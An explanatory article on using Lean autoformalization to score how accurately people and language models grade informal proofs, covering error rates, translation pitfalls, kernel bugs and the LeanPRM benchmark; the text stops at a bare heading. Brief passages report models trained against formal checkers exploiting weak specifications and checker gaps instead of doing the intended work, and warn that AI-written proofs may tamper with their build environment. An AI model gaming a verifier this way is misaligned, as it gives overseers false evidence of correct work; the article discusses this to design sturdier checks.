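# Using autoformalization to measure how accurately informal proof graders judge

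## Why measure proof graders against formal proofs?

Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language that a computer can check. Researchers use it mainly to verify theorems, but they can also use it to measure how accurately people and language models judge proofs written in ordinary prose. Journal referees, assistants who mark homework and language models that score another model's output all have to decide whether an argument holds, and nobody knows exactly how often they are wrong.

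To count a grader's mistakes, we need to know which proofs are valid, and the usual way to find out is to ask another grader, who can also be wrong. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that checking a proof can daunt even experienced mathematicians, citing the long reviews of mathematical manuscripts and the controversy over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. Language models make checking harder because they write long proofs quickly and their errors often look plausible. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, describe checking such proofs as a growing bottleneck.

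Solutions to problems with a short answer are easy to grade by comparing their answer with the known one, but a proof has no final answer to compare. Even when an answer exists, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that this comparison passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose for a human reader. It mixes words with symbols, and much of the meaning is in the words, so the reader has to fill in what the author left unsaid. A proof grader is a person or model that reads an informal proof and either judges whether it is valid or gives it a mark. Choosing a pass mark turns marks into verdicts, and a stricter pass mark lets through fewer invalid proofs but rejects more valid ones.

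Take 100 proofs, of which 60 are valid and 40 are not, and suppose that a grader gives these verdicts:

| | Valid proofs | Invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 57 | 10 (false accepts) |
| Grader rejects | 3 (false rejects) | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The false accept rate is the share of invalid proofs that the grader accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false reject rate is the share of valid proofs that the grader rejects, here 3 out of 60, or 5%.

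Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference. The grader in the table judges 87 of 100 proofs correctly, but a grader that accepted every proof would still judge 60 correctly. Accuracy also depends on the mix of valid and invalid proofs. A model attempting hard problems could easily produce 1,000 proofs of which only 100 are valid. If the errors are as easy to spot as before, the same grader will accept about 95 of the valid proofs and 225 of the invalid ones. About seven in ten of the proofs it accepts will then be wrong, even though its two error rates are unchanged.

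Rates of this size are plausible. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared the marks of seven language models with those of human experts on university-level proofs. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. If both figures cover the same proofs, then out of every 100 proofs, the model passed at least 22.5 that the experts failed. The experts failed only 32.3 out of every 100, so the model's false accept rate, taking the experts' verdicts as the truth, was at least about 70%. Pass rates alone give only this lower bound. Calculating the actual rate requires the model's verdict on each proof and a trustworthy answer as to whether that proof is correct.

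### The price of expert marks

The obvious source of such answers is a panel of experts. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science and matched them to problems in the fields where they publish. Five language models attempted 272 problems and produced more than 1,300 proofs. The organizers assigned two experts to each problem when possible, and a third settled disagreements. The marking took over 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes per proof. The proofs were at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, and a research paper can take a referee far longer.

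Labelling individual steps takes many more labels. For OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people judge the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They collected 1,085,590 step labels. After they discarded the labels used for quality control and those from tasks that labellers could not complete, about 800,000 remained, covering 75,000 solutions. Human labels were too expensive for several of their comparisons, so the team used a large model to label the steps instead.

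Paying people to grade proofs doesn't guarantee correct grades either. The PRM800K labellers had an easier task than most proof graders because they could see the correct final answer. But for the main phase of the work, Lightman and colleagues gave candidates a 30-question screening test and accepted those who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. Expert marks are still the better reference for some purposes, but experts also make errors, and measuring their error rates raises the same problem of what to check their marks against.

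### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a formal language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to the Lean reference manual, Leonardo de Moura began the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users can build on Mathlib, its main shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that Mathlib has over two million lines of code and covers most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list more than 220,000 theorems.

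The table below shows a short informal proof beside a Lean version. The Lean code is lightly adapted from an example in *Classic Proofs*, an online collection of textbook arguments in both forms.

| Informal proof | Lean version |
|---|---|
| If n is an odd integer, then n² is odd. | `theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : Odd (n ^ 2) := by` |
| Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. | `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn` |
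| We show that n² is one more than twice 2k² + 2k. | `use 2 * k ^ 2 + 2 * k` |
| Put 2k + 1 in place of n. | `rw [hk]` |
| Expanding the brackets gives 4k² + 4k + 1 on both sides. | `ring` |

In the first row, `ℤ` stands for the integers, `hn` labels the assumption that n is odd, and `Odd (n ^ 2)` is the claim. The other rows are the proof. Each holds a tactic, which is a command that simplifies the current goal, and the proof is complete when no goal remains. The tactic `obtain` unpacks the definition of "odd", `use` supplies the number that the definition asks for, `rw` substitutes for n, and `ring` does the algebra.

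Lean does not rely on the `ring` tactic being free of mistakes. It translates the whole text into a much plainer core language, and the kernel, Lean's small core program, then accepts or rejects the result. The Lean reference manual explains that the kernel can be so small because the core language is simple. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that a tactic can be as complicated as its programmer likes, because it must still produce a proof in the kernel's language.

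Formal proofs are useful for measuring graders because the verdict on them does not depend on a reader's attention. The kernel applies the same rules to the last line of a long proof as to the first. Other people can also repeat the check quickly with other software. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, a public comparison of checking programs, the fastest program checked all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. The software can have bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows one, now patched, that let a bogus proof through. Still, a bug in one shared program is easier to find and fix than lapses of attention among thousands of readers.

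Formal verification does not require anyone to understand the whole argument. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that the Fields medallist Peter Scholze finished a proof so intricate that he was not certain it was correct, and asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, whether Lean could check it. According to slides from the Lean project (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it.

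That project took a team of specialists, and as long as formalization needed such people, it was no cheaper than expert marking. This changed during 2026. Taylor recalls that getting a language model to formalize a paper was far from trivial in February but became significantly easier over the next nine months. In September an internal model at Anthropic formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Buzzard reported in *FLT* (2026) on his blog, Xena. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have since used Lean and language models to label 152,005 steps in 10,634 informal proofs without human annotators.

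### What the kernel does not see

Lean cannot check an informal proof until it has been translated into a formal language. Statement autoformalization is the machine translation of a theorem's claim, which is the first row in the example above. Proof autoformalization is the machine translation of the argument, which is the remaining rows. Mathematicians often use the word "theorem" for both the claim and the argument, as Buzzard remarks in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but Lean treats them separately. It will compile a false statement if the statement is well formed, but it will not compile a proof of one.

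A formal text is faithful if it has the same meaning as the informal text it translates. Suppose the translator writes `ℕ`, the natural numbers, instead of `ℤ` in the first row. The other rows still work and the kernel accepts the proof, but the theorem no longer covers negative numbers.

A formal proof can also be unfaithful to the informal proof even when its statement is perfect. Mathlib already contains the theorem that every power of an odd number is odd, so the single line `exact hn.pow` can replace the last four rows, and the kernel will accept it. This proves the right claim but doesn't show whether the algebra in the left-hand column was correct.

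A formal label is a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" that researchers give an informal proof based on a formal check. Formal labels can replace expert marks in the two-by-two table, which lets researchers calculate any grader's false accept and false reject rates, but they seldom exist for every proof. Coverage is the share of proofs or claims for which the formal pipeline returns a usable verdict, and the error rates describe the grader's performance only on that share.

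The grader reads the informal proof, but the kernel checks its formal translation. For example, a student might expand (2k + 1)² as 4k² + 2k + 1, rewrite this as 2(2k² + k) + 1 and conclude that n² is odd. The conclusion is true but the algebra is wrong, so a careful grader rejects the proof. A model that translates the proof may well put the correct expression, 2k² + 2k, into the Lean version. The kernel then accepts that version, the student's proof is labeled "valid", and the grader's correct rejection is counted as a false reject. A translation that corrects an error in the informal proof without reporting it is called a silent repair.

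A translation mistake can also make a valid proof fail in Lean. If the translator of the correct proof types `rw [← hk]`, which substitutes in the wrong direction, Lean reports an error. This is an incidental failure, a failure to formalize that is unrelated to whether the mathematics is right. Anyone who takes the error to mean that the informal proof is wrong will label a sound argument "invalid" and count the grader's correct acceptance as a false accept.

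According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Lean also cannot establish that the formal proof matches the informal argument, because its kernel checks only the formal proof. When a grader's verdict differs from the formal label, the grader may have misjudged the proof, or the translation may have changed it.

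## How is an informal proof turned into a label that a grader can be scored against?

A pipeline that labels informal proofs has to distinguish the grader's mistakes from the translator's. Researchers therefore check the translation twice, once after the theorem's statement is translated into Lean and again after the argument is translated. If they cannot tell what a result means, they leave the proof unlabeled.

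### One proof, from verdict to label

Suppose a model has to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd integer n, and it writes this:

> Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). This number is divisible by 4, and it is also divisible by 2. Therefore it is divisible by 8.

A grader reads the proof and accepts it. The theorem is true, but the proof's last sentence does not follow from the one before it, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 2 but not by 8. A sound proof would include the fact that either k or k + 1 is even, which supplies the missing factor of 2.

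Researchers first store the problem and the proof exactly as the grader saw them, along with the grader's verdict. Whoever translates the proof should not see that verdict. A translator who knows that the grader rejected a proof might give up on it sooner, and the label would then partly depend on the grader's opinion.

The translator begins with the theorem's claim:

```
theorem eight_dvd (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1
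```

The sign `∣` means "divides". To check a Lean statement that has no proof yet, researchers put `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean accepts this placeholder with a warning, and if it reports no errors, the statement is well formed.

A well-formed formal statement can still misstate the original problem. If the translator leaves out `hn`, the theorem also covers even numbers and is false, because 2² − 1 is 3. Lean can then prove that it is false, and without a further check the researchers would label the informal proof wrong because of the translator's mistake. To guard against such mistakes, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, had a model translate each formal question back into English and compare the result with the original.

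Once the statement has passed, the translator turns to the argument and writes down what each sentence claims.

| Sentence in the proof | Claim in Lean |
|---|---|
| n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. | `hk : n = 2 * k + 1` |
| n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). | `h1 : n ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * k * (k + 1)` |
| This number is divisible by 4, and also by 2. | `h2 : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` and `h3 : 2 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1` |
| Therefore it is divisible by 8. | `8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1`, using only `h2` and `h3` |

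In the last row, the translator must decide which earlier facts the step may use. The informal proof bases its conclusion on divisibility by 4 and by 2, so a faithful translation allows only `h2` and `h3`. If the translator also allows `h1`, a capable prover will prove that k(k + 1) is even and fill in the missing argument, which would be a silent repair.

With the faithful version, Lean accepts the first three rows but not the last. Lean reports where the formal proof stops, but the failure could still be incidental. For example, the translator may have overlooked a useful fact in Mathlib. Lean has no separate verdict of "false", so showing that a claim is false requires a proof of its negation.

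The step relies on the rule that every integer divisible by both 4 and 2 is divisible by 8, which can be formally disproved with the counterexample 12. The researchers can then label the informal proof "invalid" and count the grader's acceptance as a false accept. If the author had written the sound version, the translator could have cited the evenness of k(k + 1) in the last row, the kernel would have accepted the whole proof, and the grader's acceptance would have counted as correct.

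### What each outcome shows

The flawed proof above ended in a refutation, but a pipeline can stop in several other places.

| Outcome | What it shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Lean cannot read any translation of the theorem | Nothing about the proof | None |
| The formal statement is not faithful | Nothing about the proof, whatever the kernel reports | None |
| The kernel accepts a formal proof that follows the informal one | The theorem is true and the argument works | Valid |
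| The kernel accepts a formal proof that takes a different route | The theorem is true, but the argument may be wrong | None |
| The kernel accepts a proof that the theorem is false | No argument for the theorem can be valid | Invalid |
| The kernel accepts a proof that a necessary step is false | The argument fails, even if the theorem is true | Invalid |
| Nobody finds either a formal proof or a refutation | Nothing about the proof | None |

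From the third row on, the table assumes that the formal statement is faithful. Refuting the theorem is the easiest way to get a label, because the researchers don't have to translate the argument. If they prove the theorem instead, they still have to translate the argument, because the formal proof may not use the author's argument, as with `exact hn.pow` in the odd-square example.

Many proofs will end up in the last row. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) record one of five results for each answer they send to Lean: the formal statement is proved, Lean accepts the statement but it isn't proved, the statement contains a type error, the search for a proof runs out of time, or there is no usable translation. Only a proof is evidence about the mathematics. Any of the other results can be an incidental failure,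 so they do not treat a missing proof as a negative label.

Counting unlabelled proofs as invalid can greatly inflate a grader's measured false accept rate. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a grader reads 60 valid and 40 invalid proofs and wrongly accepts 10 of the invalid ones, a false accept rate of 25%. The pipeline correctly labels 50 of the valid proofs and 20 of the invalid ones, so coverage is 70%. If the grader accepted 4 of those 20 invalid proofs, its measured false accept rate is 20%, close to the true rate. If the researchers instead call all 30 unlabelled proofs invalid, and the grader accepted 15 of them, the measured rate rises to 19 out of 50, or 38%, even though 9 of those 15 proofs are valid and the grader was right to accept them.

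### Whole proofs, single steps and final answers

A formal check can apply to a whole proof, a single step or only the final answer. This choice determines what a grader's score can measure. Four projects from 2025 tried these options, mainly to train better models or to choose among their answers.

Leang and colleagues gave one label to each worked solution. They had models from OpenAI write and solve new questions in the style of two existing collections of school and competition problems, used GPT-4o to translate the solutions, and ran the translations in Lean. A solution counted as "verified" if every step passed and as "false" if Lean refuted any step. If the code failed to run, the result was an "error", and GPT-4o received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The retries raised the share of runnable translations from 60% to 87%.

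Besides saving data, retries avoid a bias that Leang and colleagues describe: throwing a question away after one failed attempt would tilt the collection towards simple problems. But retries can also make the labels less reliable for measuring graders. The translator changes something in response to each error message, and if the fault lies in the informal argument, the change that finally makes the code run may silently repair it. Even with retries, in a sample of 2,000 questions, 30% dropped out while the pipeline was formalizing the question, and about 5% of the rest ended in an error, so roughly two thirds received a verdict.

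Labels for whole proofs fit the grader's task best, because the grader gives one verdict per proof, but they are hard to obtain for long arguments. If each step has a 95% chance of getting through the pipeline, independently of the others, a 20-step proof gets through only about 36% of the time. A whole-proof label also doesn't show whether a grader rejected a bad proof because of the actual mistake or because of something harmless.

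Labels for single steps help with both problems. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) split a model's solution into steps and had GPT-4o write a small Lean theorem for each. For instance, when a step derives a new inequality from an old one, the old inequality becomes the theorem's assumption and the new one its goal. These theorems are much easier than the original problem, and existing theorem-proving models could prove more than 80% of them in a limited number of attempts.

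Each step in Safe ends in one of four states: it needs no check, its translation into Lean failed, its Lean statement was proved, or its Lean statement was left unproved. None of these states means that the step is wrong. Liu and colleagues knew that a missing proof was weak evidence of an error, so they fed the sequence of states into a small neural network to produce a score between 0 and 1. They combined this with another model's score to pick the best of five solutions. That works for choosing among answers, where an occasional misjudgement does little harm, but a score such as 0.4 can't serve as a label for counting a grader's errors.

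FoVer, another project from 2025, also labelled individual steps. It used Z3, an automatic solver, for logic problems and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, for theorem proving.

Labeling each step is not enough, because a proof can fail even when every step in it is true. For example, a proof about all integers might treat the even ones correctly and omit the odd ones. Someone also has to check that the steps together prove the theorem, and the simplest way is to compile them in Lean as a single proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do this in their 2026 benchmark, where a proof counts as correct only if its Lean code compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the informal steps match the code.

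The easiest option is to check only the final answer, without formalizing the argument that leads to it. According to Bourigault and colleagues, FANS, the fourth of the 2025 projects, used Lean 4 to formalize questions together with their proposed answers, to help choose between those answers. Their own pipeline similarly extracts the answer from a solution, treats 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as the same answer, and uses Lean to try to prove that this answer solves the problem.

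Even when the goal is only to check final answers, a wrong answer can have a Lean proof, because the formal statement may not express the original problem. Bourigault and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and looked at the most common answer that had a Lean proof. That answer was correct 96% of the time when most of the sampled solutions had proved answers, but only 20% of the time when few did. Sometimes two different answers to the same problem both had Lean proofs. The pipeline then discarded both, since such a conflict usually points to a bad translation.

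Labels based on the final answer can show that a grader wrongly accepted a solution, but not that it wrongly rejected one. A wrong answer means the solution contains an error somewhere, so a grader who accepted it made a mistake. But flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer, and scoring against these labels would penalize a careful grader for rejecting it.

### What must hold before a Lean acceptance counts

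In a November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if a model wrote it. The first two are whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. The other two, quoted in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, are whether the code proves the theorem as stated and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Scoring a grader also requires asking whether the formal proof follows the informal argument.

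The most common gap is a leftover `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, unless that proof contains `sorry`. But the mark still appears if the `sorry` is in an earlier result that the proof relies on. The Lean reference manual therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists everything assumed without proof in a theorem's proof and in the results it relies on. Any `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

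The same list exposes added axioms. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Any other axiom needs an explanation, which may be innocent. For example, an informal proof may cite a textbook theorem that Mathlib lacks, so the translator declares it as an axiom. The kernel's acceptance then establishes the result only if that theorem is true and the translator stated it correctly. Researchers can keep such a proof as a conditional result but should not mix it with the fully checked ones.

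An unfamiliar axiom can also mean that the proof used native evaluation, in which compiled code does a calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. According to the reference manual, external checkers cannot repeat this calculation. If every label must pass an independent check, the pipeline has to forbid native evaluation.

### Rebuilding the proof in a clean environment

A successful compile on the machine where a model wrote the code is weak evidence, since the model may have changed something on that machine. Researchers should compile the code again on a different machine, with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. Buzzard tried this with Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could not damage his files, and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about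 its work until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The short proofs in a typical grading dataset don't need such a powerful machine.

Lean's developers offer a stricter tool, called comparator, for untrusted code. The current Lean reference manual recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, and it includes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in that category. Most of the formal proofs in an automatic labelling pipeline are AI-written and unreviewed.

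The researcher writes the theorem statement in a trusted "challenge" file for Comparator, and the model's proof goes into a "solution" file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a settings file names the theorem and the permitted axioms. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it runs the proof through the kernel again and checks that it proves the theorem in the challenge file. In a labelling pipeline, the challenge file should hold the statement that passed the faithfulness check. Otherwise, a model could prove a different statement and the researchers would attach the result to the wrong informal proof.

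These precautions matter more when the translating model has trained against a formal checker. Training rewards such a model each time the checker accepts its output, and models have learned to exploit gaps in the checker's setup. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, had to add tests beyond compilation while training a theorem-proving model with 560 billion parameters. One test compares the meaning of the formal statement with the original problem, and another compares the submitted proof with the statement the model was supposed to prove.

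A similar problem appeared in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write verified programs, and their reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But many tasks had weak formal specifications, which the models exploited instead of writing the intended programs. A pipeline that used only the checker's acceptance as its label would have marked these programs as correct. Tan removed the faulty tasks and trained again, letting the models revise their work after feedback, and the pass rate on the cleaned-up benchmark rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

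### When the kernel itself is wrong

All of this assumes that the kernel rejects false proofs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers that has been open for nearly a century. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel skipped a check when it processed certain definitions. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition and implies every other statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the bug was reported.

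A week-old version of nanoda, the usual choice for a second kernel, also accepted the disproof. Nanoda should have caught the error, because Chris Bailey wrote it independently in another programming language. But that version had a different bug, which its developers had just fixed, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Comparator offered no protection either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

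Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took this as evidence that independent checkers add little. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura argued that a second kernel still helps as long as people keep both kernels up to date, because fooling both programs had taken two unrelated bugs.

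The bugs found over the next few weeks mostly support de Moura. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to find more bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of those that de Moura listed on August 1. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes a later bug that led both the official kernel and nanoda to accept a false proof. A second kernel evidently catches many errors that the first misses, though two independent programmers can still make the same mistake.

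Since October, Lean has offered stronger protection through a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs a proof through the official kernel and four additional ones (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of the additional kernels, con-leche, and proved under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, that its algorithm cannot accept a contradiction as long as the set theory behind the proof is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, but compiler faults could still affect the running program. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

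Kernel bugs are unlikely to make many labels wrong by accident. The Collatz bug was reachable only through code that passes definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal front end, which a plain translation of a proof does not require. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

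## What have graders scored when measured against formal labels?

LeanPRM-Bench, released by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues in October 2026, appears to be the only published benchmark that scores graders of informal proofs against formal labels. The best of the four commercial models they tested labelled every step correctly in 80.3% of the benchmark's 200 proofs.

### How LeanPRM labels a proof

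The pipelines described so far translate existing informal proofs. LeanPRM, the method behind the benchmark, largely avoids such translation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took about 17,800 theorems that already had Lean statements and asked a model to prove each one in numbered steps, each with a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the matching line of Lean. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier batch.

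The model had one attempt per theorem and received no feedback from Lean. The researchers needed its mistakes, and feedback would have led it to correct them or abandon the proof. They never asked for a faulty proof, so the errors come from attempts at correct ones.

Lean then checks the steps in order. Every step before the first failure is "correct", and the failing step and all later ones are "incorrect". One of the published examples concerns this theorem: for every exponent k of at least 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its own divisors. The model's attempt has five steps:

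1. Fix N.
2. Try n = 1.
3. Split the goal into two parts.
4. Show that 1 is greater than N.
5. Show that 1 divides 1.

Lean stops at step 4, so steps 4 and 5 count as incorrect under this rule, even though step 5 is true on its own. Step 2 counts as correct, although a teacher would probably say that choosing n = 1 was the mistake. Lean identifies the line where the formal proof breaks, but the bad idea may have come earlier.

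A proof can fail in Lean because of the code alone, so a second model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the code is at fault. It may patch a syntax error once, without changing the mathematics. It also discards proofs whose prose and code disagree. After an audit, the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was of a kind usually caused by the code alone. That left 10,634 proofs, 6,370 of them correct and 4,264 incorrect. Coverage of the original list of theorems is about 60%.

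The researchers checked the Lean code less strictly than Lean's developers recommend. In the whole corpus, 605 proofs contain the placeholder `sorry` or `admit`, or `native_decide`, the tactic for native evaluation. A text search found no placeholders in the benchmark's correct proofs, but the researchers did not check the earlier results those proofs depend on.

### What four commercial models scored

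The benchmark has 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs. The grader reads the problem and the numbered prose steps, without the Lean code, and labels each step. Its score, exact step-label accuracy, is the share of proofs in which it labels every step correctly.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran the models on two benchmarks with human labels. For the first, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad problems. The second, IMO-GradingBench, from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,000 solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each with an expert's mark from 0 to 7.

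| Model | LeanPRM-Bench (formal labels, exact accuracy) | Hard2Verify (human labels, balanced accuracy) | IMO-GradingBench (human marks, balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 83.1% | 80.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of valid proofs that a grader accepts and the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Fable 5.1's 86.0% on Hard2Verify therefore means that its false accept rate and false reject rate average 14%. The formal column is harder to convert into error rates because a model that rejects an invalid proof but blames the wrong step gets no credit, just as if it had accepted the proof. In all three columns, a grader that accepted everything would score 50%.

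The models' ranking changes with the labels. Opus 5 is first on LeanPRM-Bench, last on Hard2Verify and third on IMO-GradingBench, while Fable 5.1 is first on the latter two, which are human-labelled. Some of this variation is probably chance. With 200 proofs, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so Opus 5's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 on LeanPRM-Bench is weak evidence that it grades better.

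The way the benchmark was built may also have affected the scores. Opus 5 served as the judge in the audit used to decide which kinds of failure to remove, so the remaining labels may slightly favor it. Sonnet 5, which came last, wrote most of the proofs, and a model may miss the same mistakes when grading that it missed when writing.

The grader's prompt also affects its score. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested GPT-5 on Hard2Verify with their own prompt and measured 89.7%, using the same kind of balanced accuracy. None of the four newer models scored that high with the LeanPRM prompt.

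### The 26 proofs that all four models mislabel

In one run, all four models mislabelled the same 26 proofs, or 13% of the benchmark. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect fewer than one such proof in 200. Either these proofs contain errors that are hard for all current models to locate, or something is wrong with the labels.

One of the 26 is a proof that any 1985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof relies on whether the exponent of each prime in a number is odd or even. There are nine primes below 26, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. For example, 2 and 18 (2 × 3²) have the same pattern, and their product is 36, or 6².

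Step 5 is the claim that from any n such numbers we can set aside at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern, so we set those two aside and repeat. Step 6 applies this to the 1985 numbers and takes the square root of each pair's product. Its conclusion is that there are at least 737 different roots.

The formal label puts the first error at step 5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say the argument there does not justify the count. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted every step. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected only from step 6 onwards.

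The prose supports Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because step 6 has a gap. Step 5 correctly counts pairs, since each round uses up two numbers and adds one pair. Step 6 counts roots instead and overlooks that two pairs can share a root. For example, 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 are both 36, so these two pairs give only one root, 6. The gap is easy to close, since the four numbers then multiply to 6⁴, which is what the theorem asks for.

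The formal check found a real gap and labeled it at step 5, because the Lean version of that step already indexes the pairs by their roots. In the prose, the gap doesn't appear until step 6. The benchmark scores all four graders zero, although Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right to reject the proof as a whole and Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 were wrong to accept it.

In a second published case, the label depends on the convention that an unfinished proof is marked incorrect at its last step. The theorem is that the sum of certain quadratic functions is zero at two different points. The proof establishes an inequality but never produces the two points, and its last step, step 19, ends with "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i". Step 19 is therefore labeled incorrect, but all four models accepted all 19 steps. A careful grader should have rejected the proof because it is unfinished. But a definition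 cannot be false, and the prompt did not include an instruction to mark the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained small models on LeanPRM's labels, and the results suggest that conventions explain several more of the 26. One of these models, with only 4 billion parameters, labelled eight of them exactly. It is unlikely to be better at mathematics than Opus 5, since it mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labelled correctly, including one with a simple algebra mistake, a wrong coefficient. It probably did better on the eight because it had learned LeanPRM's conventions for which steps to mark wrong.

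Some of the errors are in the graders' judgments and some are in the labels, but nobody knows the proportions. The researchers checked their labels only with another model. Until mathematicians regrade the 26 proofs, each commercial model's score is uncertain by up to 13 points.

### Training a grader on formal labels

Another way to test the labels is to train a grader on them and see whether it then agrees with human experts about other proofs. If the labels were mostly noise, training on them should not produce that agreement.

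Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it for reproducing LeanPRM's labels. They trained a second copy in the same way on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset, and a third to solve problems instead of grading them. The table shows how well each copy agreed with the human marks in IMO-GradingBench.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Balanced accuracy |
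|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.8% |
| Trained to solve problems | 52.4% |
| Trained on PRM800K's human labels | 57.0% |
| Trained on LeanPRM's formal labels | 66.4% |

The LeanPRM version also beat the PRM800K version on Hard2Verify, 72.8% to 63.1%. The experts who marked its proofs were not involved in LeanPRM, so the formal labels must contain information about validity that carries over to human judgement.

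It is less clear that the gain comes from Lean's labels. PRM800K consists mainly of solutions to problems with a short answer, while LeanPRM consists of proofs, so training on proofs may explain part of the gain. To find out, the researchers would have to train another copy on the same LeanPRM proofs, labelled by a language model instead of Lean. They acknowledge that they did not do this and cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the labels.

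The PRM800K version mostly failed by being too lenient. It accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, although the experts considered only about 30% fully correct. These figures and its balanced accuracy imply a false accept rate of roughly 75% and a false reject rate of roughly 11%.

The gain from formal labels looks smaller in practical use. When the LeanPRM version picked one proof from 16 attempts at the same problem, it chose a fully correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. All the commercial models in the earlier table also score well above it on IMO-GradingBench.

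### How labelling conventions move the scores

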